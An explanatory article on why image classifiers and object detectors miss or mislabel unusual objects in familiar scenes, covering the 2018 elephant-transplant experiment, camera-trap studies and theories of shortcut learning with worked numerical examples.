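# Why image classifiers fail when an unusual object appears in a familiar scene, and what this shows about learned features

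## Classifiers, detectors and two ways an unexpected object can defeat them

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". The network learns to tell these apart from a large collection of pictures that people have labelled, rather than from rules written by hand. These networks do very well on pictures like the ones they learned from, but they can miss or misname an object in an unexpected place, even when any person could plainly see what it is.

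In the best-known example, from *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted a cut-out elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. A leading recognition system of the day missed the elephant in several positions and labelled it a chair in one. Researchers disagree about why this happens, and their disagreement is about whether such a network learned what an elephant looks like, what a picture with an elephant in it looks like, or some blend of the two.

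### From pixels to confidences

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), a lecture from Stanford's computer vision course, gives the example of a colour picture of 800 by 600 pixels. The computer stores it as 1.44 million whole numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). You can't tell from any single number whether the picture shows an elephant, and all of the numbers change when the camera moves.

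A neural network processes this grid in layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives from the previous layer and passes on the result. John Tsotsos, one of the three researchers behind the elephant experiment, described this as "like a pipeline" in Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*. Early layers respond to small details such as edges, later ones to curves and shapes, and the last ones to larger things, up to whole scenes. A feature is a pattern in the image that the network has learned to respond to and uses in its decision. For the label "elephant", a useful feature might be a trunk or wrinkled grey skin, but it might also be dry yellow grass, because the pattern doesn't have to be on the object.

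The final layer turns features into a score for each class on the list. To score a class, the network multiplies each feature by the weight that class gives it, adds up the products and adds a constant. Li and colleagues work through the same calculation on a toy image, using its four raw pixels instead of features. The pixel values are 56, 231, 24 and 2, the weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is −96.8. Because the score is a sum, a strong response to grass can make up for a weak response to a trunk.

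Scores can be any size, positive or negative, which makes them awkward to read. A formula called softmax converts them into confidences between 0 and 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₖ))

Here sᵢ is the score of class i, k is the number of classes on the list, and exp(s) is the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power s. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. In the Stanford example the picture shows a cat, and the network gives "cat" a score of 3.2 and two wrong classes 5.1 and −1.7. The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and the confidences are 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The network therefore picks a wrong class, and a lead of 1.9 in score makes its confidence in that class almost seven times its confidence in "cat".

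Softmax scores sum to 1 across the classes on the list, with no share for "none of these" unless the designer has added such a class. This is part of the reason a very strange picture can still get a confident label. When a picture may have several labels at once, designers usually replace softmax with a separate yes-or-no score for each class. These scores need not sum to 1, but the list of classes is still fixed.

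Detection is harder than classification because a detector must draw a box around each object in an image as well as label it. MIT's *Object Recognition*, a textbook chapter, says that most detectors work in three steps: they propose candidate boxes, run a classifier on the contents of each one, and discard the redundant boxes. Many candidates contain no labelled object, so the detector is trained to assign them to an extra class called "background". Unlike an ordinary classifier, a detector can therefore fail to report an object at all, either because it assigned the box to the background class or because its confidence fell below the threshold for reporting.

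The system that missed the elephant was a detector, although people often call it a classifier. For most purposes the difference matters little, since a detector labels the contents of a box in much the same way as a classifier labels a whole picture. It does matter when comparing results, because missing an object and calling it a chair are different errors, and a classifier with a closed list of labels can make only the second.

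### What training rewards

Before training, a network's scores are all about equal, so with ten classes each gets a confidence of roughly 0.1. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on a given picture. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the network's confidence in the correct label. A confidence of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. For the cat above, at 0.13, the loss is 2.04, and it would fall to 0 if the network put all its confidence on "cat". The training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over the training images.

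The loss depends on the correct label and the network's confidence in it, not on where in the picture the evidence came from. Training therefore gives weight to features that predict the label on the training images, and yellow grass can predict "elephant" as well as a trunk can. MIT makes the same point about classifiers, noting that a network that isn't required to locate the object is not penalised for recognising only a part of it, such as a car's wheels, or for using the setting, if all the pictures with grass and blue sky happen to contain horses. The network may still have learned to locate the horse internally, but its accuracy alone can't show whether it has.

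Detectors can also rely on the background to name an object, even though their training penalises a badly placed box. The loss has separate terms for position and label, so a detector incurs no extra penalty if it draws a perfect box around an elephant and then uses the grass inside the box to name it.

Sara Beery, who works on identifying animal species in pictures from fixed cameras, gave a clear example in a 2024 lecture at MIT. A network is trained to tell handwritten 4s from handwritten 9s. Every picture of a 4 has one white pixel in the top left corner, and every picture of a 9 has a white pixel one place along. The network can get every picture right by using only the pixel's position and ignoring the handwriting, but then moving the pixel to the other position changes its answer.

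The white pixel has a spurious correlation with the label, meaning that the link between them holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a link and fails when the link breaks. Natural photographs contain subtler versions. In the usual illustration, which appears in *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), camels always stand on sand and cows always stand on grass. A model can separate them perfectly well in training and then fail on a cow on sand. Shane, in *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep*, describes a network that reported sheep in treeless green landscapes that had none, after training on hand-labelled pictures, many of which contained sheep. In that example, the setting was enough to produce the label. The elephant raises the separate question of whether the wrong setting is also enough to lose the label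 when the animal is in full view.

Whether a correlation is spurious depends on where the pictures come from. The training distribution is the process that produces the training images: which objects people photograph, in what places, next to what, and how often. It always covers only a small part of what could exist. Tsotsos and Luo (2021) note that training sets are many orders of magnitude smaller than the full population of possible images, so the selection could well be biased. Standard tests do little to reveal such a bias, because the test pictures usually come from the same process as the training pictures. If the elephants in both sets stand on grass, a network that relies on grass passes the test. Machine learning theory commonly assumes that the training and test distributions are equal, which Beery said is never true in the real world.

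COCO is a collection of everyday photographs, with objects labelled in 80 classes, that researchers use to train and test detectors. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) counted how often each pair of classes appears in the same picture, known as their co-occurrence, across about 117,000 COCO training images. Toasters and microwaves appear together far more often than chance would predict. Toasters and cars seldom appear together, and no picture contains both a toaster and a giraffe.

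### An elephant with no label and an elephant out of place

Suppose a network has learned only from pictures of living rooms. Its labels include "couch", "chair", "television" and "book", but not "elephant". An elephant in a new living-room picture is an unseen object, meaning one whose class is absent from the training labels, so any label the network gives it will be wrong.

If a classifier has no "elephant" label, its failure to identify an elephant tells us very little about its features. Even if its middle layers happened to contain a perfect trunk detector, the network would still fail, because it has no "elephant" score for that detector to raise. The particular mistake might offer a hint, since a network that outputs "couch" may be responding to something large, grey and rounded.

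Researchers study this problem as open-set recognition. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) explains that a network built for a closed list of classes has to assign even an unknown object to one of them, and it often does so with high confidence. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) credits Dhamija and colleagues with finding that detectors also often put unknown objects into known classes with high confidence. Detectors can also miss an unknown object by treating it as background. The background class is easy to confuse with unknown objects, according to *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022), and the training pictures may contain objects that nobody labelled. If many training pictures contain unlabelled potted plants, training pushes the detector towards treating potted plants as background. The detector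 could also treat an elephant, which it never saw in training, as background and draw no box around it.

A different network has "elephant" on its list and has learned from many pictures of elephants, nearly all of them outdoors. It correctly labels an elephant on the savannah, but when someone cuts out that same elephant and pastes it into a living room, the network fails to detect it or labels it a chair. The elephant is now an out-of-place object, meaning that the network was trained on its class but seldom or never in such a setting.

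The fixed list of labels cannot explain this failure, because the right label was available and the network produced it when the animal stood on grass. The animal's own pixels may not have changed. The network's response to an elephant must therefore depend on something besides the elephant, so this failure is evidence about what the network learned. The cause could be the new background, but it could also be the unnaturally sharp edges that pasting leaves around the animal, or furniture that hides part of it or crowds it.

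Showing the network the same animal in its ordinary surroundings separates the two situations, because a network without a label for that animal fails there too. People understandably confuse them because both pictures are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning images that the process behind the training set would rarely or never produce, and in both cases the network appears unable to recognize an elephant.

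In the popular version of the story, a network trained only on pictures of living rooms is shown an elephant, which is an unseen object. This is a thought experiment, and no published study appears to have run it. The 2018 experiment by Rosenfeld and colleagues tested an out-of-place object. They used detectors trained on COCO, took the elephant from another COCO picture, and described what they pasted as "a trained object". Quanta Magazine's account does not mention the training pictures, so a reader could easily think the network had never seen an elephant. But it does report that the network sometimes identified the elephant correctly, which a network without an elephant label could not do.

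The two problems also have different remedies. The obvious remedy for an unseen object is to add its class to the list and supply pictures of it. Some newer detectors accept labels as text, so a user can type in "elephant", which makes the living-room-only explanation much weaker. The other problem remains: Gairola and colleagues tested a detector of this kind, and it too scored lower on familiar objects in unusual company. Photographing every class next to every other is impractical, and people can recognise objects without having seen every pair. Eighty classes make 3,160 pairs, without counting different rooms, landscapes or lighting. Rosenfeld and colleagues thought it unreasonable, in practice and in theory, to require that each pair occur in the training set.

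Researchers have offered three explanations for why networks fail on out-of-place objects, and more than one may be right. The first is that the network has learned to use the surroundings as a shortcut, because in the training images a savannah predicts the label "elephant" nearly as well as the animal does. The second is feature interference, in which the network mixes the elephant's features with those of the couch and carpet around it before choosing a label. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspected that this caused most of what they saw. The third is that relying on context is sound inference, since elephants are rare in living rooms, but like any inference from probabilities it can fail when something rare happens.

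## The 2018 experiment that put an elephant in a living room

All three explanations start from the same observations, which Rosenfeld and colleagues published in 2018. Their paper is short, and much of it is annotated pictures. Its only table of error rates covers the other objects in the room. The evidence for the missed elephant, the error that made the experiment famous, is a series of examples.

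### Moving objects between photographs

The photographs came from COCO, a dataset of everyday objects in their natural surroundings, which Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) describe in *Microsoft COCO*. A web search for "dog" mostly returns large dogs in the centre of the frame, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car", and for objects together with scenes. The resulting pictures contain an average of 3.5 classes and 7.7 labelled objects, and only about one in ten shows a single class. They wanted cluttered pictures partly because small or ambiguous objects can often be identified only from what is around them. A detector trained on COCO therefore has many chances to learn which objects appear together.

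COCO also includes a mask for each labelled object. Paid workers traced the outlines, so a program can cut an elephant out of a photograph without including any of the grass around it.

Rosenfeld and colleagues call their method "object transplanting". They picked two random pictures from COCO's validation set, which is kept apart for testing, and chose a random object in one of them. They copied only the pixels inside the object's mask onto the other picture, then moved the object in 10-pixel steps across a grid of positions, always keeping all of it inside the frame. A typical photograph yields about a thousand test pictures. They skipped objects so large that they fit in very few positions, and objects too small to identify without their surroundings. They placed objects without regard to floors or gravity, so an elephant can end up floating near the ceiling.

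The test pictures resemble adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a network fail, usually by amounts too small for a person to notice. But the pasted object is easy to see, and the researchers did not have to search for a harmful change. They produced errors just by sliding the object across another photograph.

They ran five detectors from a public software library, all trained on COCO. The usual score for a detector, average precision, combines precision (the share of reported boxes that are right) with recall (the share of labelled objects found) and averages the result over the classes. Out of 100, the five scored 21, 33, 36, 37 and 43 on COCO. The one at 43 was among the strongest then available, but took 1.83 seconds per picture, about three times as long as the runner-up. Detectors have improved considerably since then. A table in *YOLO26* (2026) lists one at 59.9,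 and those that Gairola and colleagues trained or tested reached about 52 to 59, but still did worse on objects in unusual combinations.

### The elephant moves around the room

The living-room series used the strongest of the five detectors. Quanta Magazine describes the original photograph as showing a man on the edge of a shabby chair, leaning forward as he plays a video game. The detector found the man, a couch, a television, a chair and some books, all with high confidence.

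Rosenfeld and colleagues list five positions at which the detector drew no box around the pasted elephant, and one at which it called the elephant a chair. Where it did detect the elephant, its confidence could change sharply from one position to another. Adding the elephant also affected the detection of other objects. The detector no longer found a cup in two of the pictures or a book in five, and in one picture it relabeled a chair as a couch. Some of these objects were far from the elephant.

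The elephant's pixels and the room stay the same throughout the series. The rarity of elephants in living rooms can't by itself explain why the detector finds the animal in one place and misses it in another, because the pairing is equally rare at every position. Something that varies with position must also contribute, such as which objects are next to the elephant, what it hides, or how it lines up with the grid of numbers inside the network.

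The researchers conceded that an elephant in a living room might look contrived, so they generated more examples from random pairs of images. In one, they pasted a keyboard into a picture of hot dogs on a table. The strongest detector found the keyboard with high confidence, but it now labelled one partly hidden hot dog as both a sandwich and a doughnut, and the visible part of a small sign as a book. With the keyboard in other places, it reported a couch in the area below the table and a teddy bear where the other hot dog lay. In another picture, a pasted bear led the detector to report a kite, a knife and a mobile phone.

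These pictures are not a fair sample of the thousand or so that each pair produces. Rosenfeld and colleagues ranked the results by how many new classes the detector reported compared with the original picture, and displayed the ones with new detections. The examples show that such errors occur in both strong and weak detectors, but not how often.

### What the error rates count

To estimate frequency, the researchers took 29 images and moved the pasted object in steps of 5 pixels. At each position they compared the detector's boxes before and after pasting. They paired old boxes with new ones of the same class, choosing the pairs so that the total overlap was as large as possible. The usual measure of overlap is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, so identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. The match score for the whole picture is then

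S = (sum of the overlaps of the paired boxes) / max(n′ − 1, n)

where n is the number of boxes in the original picture and n′ the number after pasting. The researchers subtract 1 so that a box around the pasted object does not lower the score.

Suppose the detector finds five objects in the original room, including a cup. After the elephant is pasted in, the detector misses the cup but finds the elephant and the other four objects, each of those four with an overlap of 0.95. The overlaps add up to 3.8, the larger of 5 − 1 and 5 is 5, and the score is 3.8 / 5 = 0.76. If the detector misses both the cup and the elephant, the overlaps still add up to 3.8 and the larger of 4 − 1 and 5 is still 5, so the score is again 0.76. If it misses the elephant but finds all five original objects exactly where they were, the score is 1.

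The rates therefore measure how adding the elephant affected detection of the other objects in the room. They don't cover whether the detector found the elephant itself. Rosenfeld and colleagues give no separate figure for that, so the experiment doesn't show what percentage of the time detectors miss out-of-place objects.

The table below gives the average percentage of positions at which pasting an object affected the detection of the original objects. Each column is a threshold, and smaller changes count as effects at higher thresholds.

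| Positions and rule for matching | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 10.3 | 20.6 | 31.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 |
| All positions, with boxes of different classes allowed to match | 6.6 | 15.9 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any original box | 3.1 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
| Pasted object covers no original box | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 9 | 22.4 |

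At a threshold of 0.5, the pasted object affected the other detections at 20.6% of positions. Allowing a couch to match a chair lowers this only to 15.9%, so most of the changes were boxes that vanished, appeared or moved, rather than boxes that only changed label.

Covering other objects matters much more. When the researchers kept only positions where the pasted object's box touched none of the original boxes, the figure fell to 4.5% of those positions. Much of the headline effect therefore comes from positions where the pasted object was partly in front of something. The remaining 4.5% is more surprising, because the results changed even though every object the detector had originally found was still in full view, with its pixels unchanged.

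The right-hand columns need careful reading because small shifts can count as changes. If a box 100 pixels wide moves sideways by one pixel, its overlap with its old position is about 0.98, which is a change at the 0.99 threshold. The 75.6% in the last column mostly reflects how seldom boxes are reproduced exactly, and it would be wrong to read it as a failure rate.

The meaning of the threshold is also ambiguous. In the paper's text, a position counts as affected when the match score of the whole picture falls below the threshold. In the table caption, the threshold is the smallest overlap at which two boxes count as a match. In the example of the lost cup, the score of 0.76 is above 0.5, so the position would count as unaffected under the rule in the text but affected under the rule in the caption. If the text is right, 20.6% is the rate of fairly serious disruption, and if the caption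 is right, it is the rate at which at least one object was lost or clearly displaced. Rosenfeld and colleagues also do not name the detector behind these figures or say how much the 29 images differed from one another. The figures are enough to show that the side effect is real and not very rare, but I would not rely on them for more than that.

*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang, 2019) reports the same kind of side effect in a later, larger test. Wang pasted extra objects into COCO photographs, without overlapping the existing ones, and ran eight detectors on the results, four of them commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Wang ignored detections of the pasted object and counted only errors on the original objects, which occurred in 38,345 of 292,206 test pictures (13.1%). That rate is somewhat inflated, because part of the procedure took pictures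 that had already caused an error and looked for more like them. In a pilot study that gives a cleaner comparison, Wang pasted a bird at random positions in 50 photographs, and 9.8% of the test pictures caused errors. When the bird was close to an existing object, 17.0% did.

In the main test, unlike the elephant experiment, Wang chose objects that fitted the picture. If a picture already contained birds, the program added another bird of similar appearance and size. Detectors still lost track of other objects. An extra object can therefore disturb a detector without being strange, so the side effects in the living room are weaker evidence about unusual scenes than they first appear.

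### Unnatural edges, hidden objects and unfamiliar pairs

The sharp edges that pasting leaves around the elephant may have caused the detector's errors, as Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test this, for instance by smoothing the edges or by pasting the elephant into a savannah to see whether the detector missed it there too. Without such a comparison, we can't tell from the living-room pictures how much the room and the pasting each contributed to the errors. Later researchers added controls of this kind, and Gairola and colleagues avoided pasted test pictures by generating whole scenes.

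Partial covering is a second ordinary difficulty, since detectors have long had trouble with objects that are partly hidden behind others. The researchers have a better reply here, because the bottom row of their table leaves out every position where covering could be to blame. However, this resolves the difficulty only for the side effects, and not for the elephant itself. The elephant was never hidden, because it lay on top of the picture, but its box could still contain parts of a chair or a person.

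Rosenfeld and colleagues rejected the objection that a network can't be expected to cope with two classes it has never seen together. They also copied an object from a picture and pasted the copy elsewhere in the same picture, so that the test introduced no new class or pair of classes.

Errors still appeared. In one picture, the strongest detector labelled the foot of a copied cow as a remote control when it was near a television. In another, it labelled the bottom of a partly hidden plant as a handbag or a cup when a person's hand was nearby. This kind of failure therefore doesn't require an unfamiliar pair of classes. But the researchers show only four pictures, picked at random, and give no rate, so we can't tell from this test whether unfamiliar pairs make failure more likely. The copies also had the same sharp borders as the elephant.

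The mistaken labels fit their surroundings, since remote controls are often found near televisions and people often hold cups and handbags. When part of an object was hidden or hard to make out, the detector seems to have labeled it as something that belonged there. Rosenfeld and colleagues thought that both covering and context played a role in these pictures.

### The causes that the researchers proposed

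Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested several causes for the failures: hidden objects, unnatural borders, unlikely combinations, and two features of how detectors work.

One is pooling, a step in which a network replaces the responses in a small neighbourhood with a single value, often the largest. Pooling saves computation and is supposed to make the network less sensitive to an object's exact position. But the researchers cited work by Azulay and Weiss, who had found that a small shift of the image could change a network's output dramatically. This might explain why the network detected the elephant in some positions but missed it in others a few pixels away.

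The other is the clean-up of redundant boxes, in which the detector keeps the more confident of two heavily overlapping boxes and suppresses the less confident one. Suppose the elephant partly hides a chair, and the detector no longer reports the chair. A box for a couch, which the chair's box had suppressed, can now survive and may suppress a third box farther away. Through such a chain, the elephant could change detections across the room even if the network's features for the distant objects had not changed.

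They illustrated their preferred explanation, feature interference, with a partly visible cat that a detector labelled a zebra. In their view, many apparent effects of covering an object or of its context are special cases of this interference. They offered this as a plausible explanation and did not measure what share of the errors in their table it accounts for.

One observation doesn't fit the clean-up explanation. The researchers uploaded a few of their pictures to Google's online vision service, which also reads text. The service read a distant sign as "dog bi" when a keyboard was pasted in one place and as "La Cop" when the keyboard was moved. This was a preliminary trial on arbitrarily chosen pictures, and nobody outside Google knew how the text reader worked, but the result hints that the sensitivity was not limited to the five detectors.

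### How the press told it

Quanta Magazine brought the experiment to a wide audience in September 2018. Its article opens with "Score one for the human brain" and describes a vision test that a child could easily pass. A child could surely spot the elephant, but Rosenfeld and colleagues didn't test any people. They relied on earlier work on human performance, which had found that people can recognise objects out of context but need more time.

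Gary Marcus, a neuroscientist at New York University who was not involved in the work, called the study clever and important. He told the magazine that it "reminds us that 'deep learning' isn't really that deep". "Deep" refers to the number of layers in a network, but Marcus evidently meant depth of understanding, and that claim goes further than the data. The experiment shows that a leading detector could miss an elephant, but not whether it did so because it lacked understanding or because of sharp borders and a clumsy clean-up step. Rosenfeld used the word "brittle" in the article, which is closer to the results.

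The article and the paper also differ in some details. In the article, the network sometimes calls the elephant a sheep, but the paper's text mentions only a chair. The article's caption places three errors in one picture: the elephant labelled as a chair, the missing cup and the chair labelled as a couch. The paper's caption assigns the two wrong labels to different positions.

According to the article, people do a double take when they see something unexpected, and networks fail when scenes get weird because they can't. The idea comes from Tsotsos's theory of selective tuning, in which a second pass through the visual system concentrates on the object of interest and damps the signals around it. In the paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed such a mechanism for future work. They expected it to reduce the errors but did not build a detector that had it.

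The article also warns that a car can't drive itself if it might miss a pedestrian because it passed a turkey a second earlier. The experiment used still photographs, which the detectors processed separately, so it provides no evidence that an object can cause errors after it has left the picture. Wang came closer to this scenario by pasting an extra vehicle into a photograph of traffic, after which the detector no longer reported a cyclist and several cars in it.

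Vision researchers soon used the elephant as a standard example, often interpreting it more definitely than Rosenfeld and colleagues had. The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* cites it as a case of networks being too sensitive to context, and attributes this sensitivity to training sets, which show each object in only a limited range of settings. Rosenfeld and colleagues had listed context as a possible cause but doubted it was the main one.

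## The view that networks learn the surroundings because they predict the label

The first explanation is that the network has learned to use the surroundings as a shortcut. The best-known statement of this view is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). Richard Zemel, a co-author, had also worked on the elephant experiment.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" argues that many failures that look unrelated come from shortcuts. For example, a network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could guess reasonably well from how common pneumonia was there. Animals do similar things. Rats, which have poor colour vision, once appeared to tell colours apart in a maze, but they were smelling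 the paint.

Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by which pictures they work on. Some rules fit the training pictures but fail on new pictures from the same source. A shortcut works on those new pictures too, and fails only when the pictures change in some systematic way. To demonstrate this, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the arrangement changed, so it had learned positions. A rule based on shape, or on the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), would have fitted the training pictures equally well, so the data did not indicate which rule the researchers intended.

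A network trained on photographs of cows can likewise learn to recognize either the cow or the grass, because most of the photographs contain both. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that larger collections solve the problem, since cows stand on grass in those too. If they are right, a network should have trouble recognizing a cow on a beach.

### Familiar animals in front of new cameras

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial labelling service on three photographs of cows. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the service's top five labels included "cow", "pasture" and "grass", all with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, the top five were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For the third photograph, also taken by the water, the service gave "mammal" a confidence of 0.96 but did not list "cow". These were ordinary photographs,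 so the sharp edges that complicate the elephant experiment can't explain the results. But three photographs are a small sample, and "cow" may have ranked sixth for the two by the water.

Beery and colleagues' main experiment is much larger. It uses 57,868 pictures of 15 classes of animal, taken by 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. Biologists fix these cameras in one place, and heat or motion triggers them, so no photographer chooses the shot and the background hardly changes between pictures. The researchers took a classifier already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on pictures that ten of the cameras took on even days. They then tested it on pictures the same ten cameras took on odd days, and on pictures from nine cameras that were new to it.

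| What the classifier received | Error at familiar cameras | Error at new cameras | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 19.06% | 41.04% | 115% |
| Images cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 140% |
| Full images, counting a burst as correct if any frame was | 14.92% | 28.69% | 92% |
| Cropped images, counting a burst as correct if any frame was | 5.52% | 12.06% | 118% |

The error on full images more than doubled at the new cameras, even though the animals there belonged to classes in the training set and the overall mix of classes was similar to that at the training cameras. Each camera had its own mix of species, so the classifier could have used the background as a shortcut. If one camera mostly recorded coyotes, recognising its rocks and bushes would help to predict "coyote".

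Cropping to the animal more than halved both errors. The difference between familiar and new cameras fell from 22 percentage points to 11, but the relative increase in error became larger. Part of the improvement may have come from the animal filling more of the picture. The remaining gap is also hard to interpret, because a rectangular crop still contains some background and the animals looked different from camera to camera. Some cameras used infrared light and others a white flash, and their angles and distances varied. The study therefore shows that these classifiers depended heavily on something specific to the location, but not how much of it was the background. Isolating the background's effect requires changing the background while leaving the object alone, which later researchers did with ImageNet images.

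### A worked example with cows and camels

A small example shows how training could favour the background even when the animal is also in the picture. Suppose a classifier labels pictures "cow" or "camel", and in its training pictures every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The classifier has four inputs. Three represent the background (+1 for grass, −1 for sand), and one represents the animal's shape (+1 for a cow, −1 for a camel). The background has more inputs because it usually fills more of the picture.

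The score in favour of "cow" is

s = B × b + A × a

where b is the background value, a is the animal value, A is the weight on the animal input, and B is the sum of the three background weights. With two labels, the softmax formula simplifies to a confidence in "cow" of 1 / (1 + exp(−s)).

The margin, m, is the score in favour of the correct label, which is s for a cow and −s for a camel. Training changes each weight in proportion to the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. With the usual loss, every gradient contains the factor

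g = 1 / (1 + exp(m))

which is the confidence that the classifier currently gives to the wrong label. The closer the classifier is to certainty about the right label, the less a picture changes its weights.

All the weights start at zero, so the margin is 0 and g is 0.5. The four inputs agree in every training picture, so their weights grow at the same rate, and the background's total weight, B, grows three times as fast as the animal's weight, A. When B reaches 3, A has reached 1. The background alone gives a margin of 3, which would reduce g to about 0.05, a tenth of its starting value. With the animal included, the margin is 4 and g is about 0.018. The classifier now labels every training picture correctly with a confidence of 0.98, and each picture adds only about one twenty-eighth as much to the animal's weight as the first picture did.

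For a cow on sand, the score is −3 + 1 = −2, and the confidence in "cow" is about 0.12. The classifier labels the image "camel" with a confidence of 0.88, although the animal's shape predicted the label perfectly in training.

The mechanism is strongest when the training set contains very few exceptions. For a cow on sand, g is 0.88, about 49 times its value for a cow on grass, and the gradient lowers the background weights and raises the animal weights. At these weights, one such picture in fifty would be enough to stop B from growing.

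### What gives the background its head start

In the example, the background influenced the prediction more than the object did because it had three inputs. Real networks build their own features from pixels, and researchers have proposed several reasons why the background might have more influence in them too.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) attributes networks' preference for some features over others to simplicity. It measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the labels as well as that feature allows. For instance, a nearly straight boundary based on colour can separate white swans from most bears, though it misclassifies polar bears, while shape requires a more complicated boundary but makes almost no mistakes.

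One experiment used pictures made of two halves. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1 and the bottom half was a small photograph, always a car with a 0 and a truck with a 1. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Replacing the photographs at random had no effect on their answers, whereas replacing the digits at random made the answers no better than chance. Yet one of these networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. In another test, on artificial data, a simple feature was right 95% of the time and several complex ones were always right. The networks still used only the simple feature, and so got about 5% of the test examples wrong.

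Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) relies on the simple feature in a stylised version of this data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined this bias more rigorously and established it more generally for such networks. Applying the result to photographs requires assuming that spurious features tend to be the simple ones, which Shah and colleagues call a hypothesis. This is plausible for grass but less obvious for a furnished living room. Their networks also ignored the complex feature completely, whereas the detector in the elephant experiment can't have relied on the surroundings alone, because it found the elephant in some positions.

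Another theory concerns the shrinking gradient. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* named this effect "gradient starvation" in 2018, after finding that the most frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) gave it an exact definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first in the data lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features differ in strength and training couples them. The proof assumes two labels, two features and a network so wide that its output changes almost linearly with its weights. These assumptions leave out much of how real networks form new features. Geirhos and colleagues point out that psychologists know of a similar effect in animals. An animal that has learned that a flash of light means food may fail to learn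 that a second signal predicts food equally well.

If starvation is the cause, keeping the margin small should help, because the gradient then stays large enough for other features to grow. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by penalising large scores in a network that sorted handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. The digit's colour usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in the test. Ordinary training gave 23.7% accuracy on the test and the penalty gave 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained without colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, the ordinary and penalised networks both scored 9.4%. The penalised network had therefore learned the colour too, but its predictions from colour were less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh them.

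That success needs two qualifications. The researchers acknowledge that they used the test pictures to adjust the training settings. They also followed a standard design that gives a quarter of the pictures the wrong label. This made colour a better predictor than shape during training, so relying on colour was not a mistake on that data. Their test on photographs of celebrities avoids the second problem. The task was to tell blond hair from dark, and only 0.85% of the training pictures showed blond men. The penalty raised accuracy on the group the network classified worst from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%.

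Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) explain in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that a shortcut can also remain after a network has learned the object well. Suppose exceptions in the training set have raised the cow classifier's animal weight to 8 while the background weight is still 3. A cow on sand now has a margin of 5 and gets the right label. But g is below 0.01 for every picture, so the gradient is almost zero and training could take exponentially long to remove the background weight. To test this, the researchers duplicated some training examples, which created a spurious correlation without introducing any new kind of example. The trained network relied more on the spurious feature as a result.

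The leftover weight doesn't change the answer when the cow is fully visible. If the cow is partly hidden and the animal input falls from 1 to 0.3, the score for a cow on sand is −3 + 2.4 = −0.6, and the classifier answers "camel". A network can thus classify most images with unusual backgrounds correctly and still fail when the evidence from the object is also weak.

Nagarajan and colleagues' second argument was geometric. As *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) summarises it, the usual loss favours boundaries that leave a wide margin around the training examples. Such a boundary can use a spurious feature even when the true feature alone would give perfect accuracy.

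Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They varied the two independently in artificial data and compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data, because some reliance on a correlated feature can be correct. Networks preferred the less predictive feature when it was sufficiently more available, and deeper networks did so more strongly.

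Size was one of the things that made a feature more available. Hermann and colleagues made images of a circle and a square, with the colour of each indicating the label. When the circle was much larger, a standard image classifier relied on its colour more than was optimal, even if the square's colour was the better predictor. Backgrounds are usually larger than the objects in front of them, so size could explain their advantage without appealing to simplicity.

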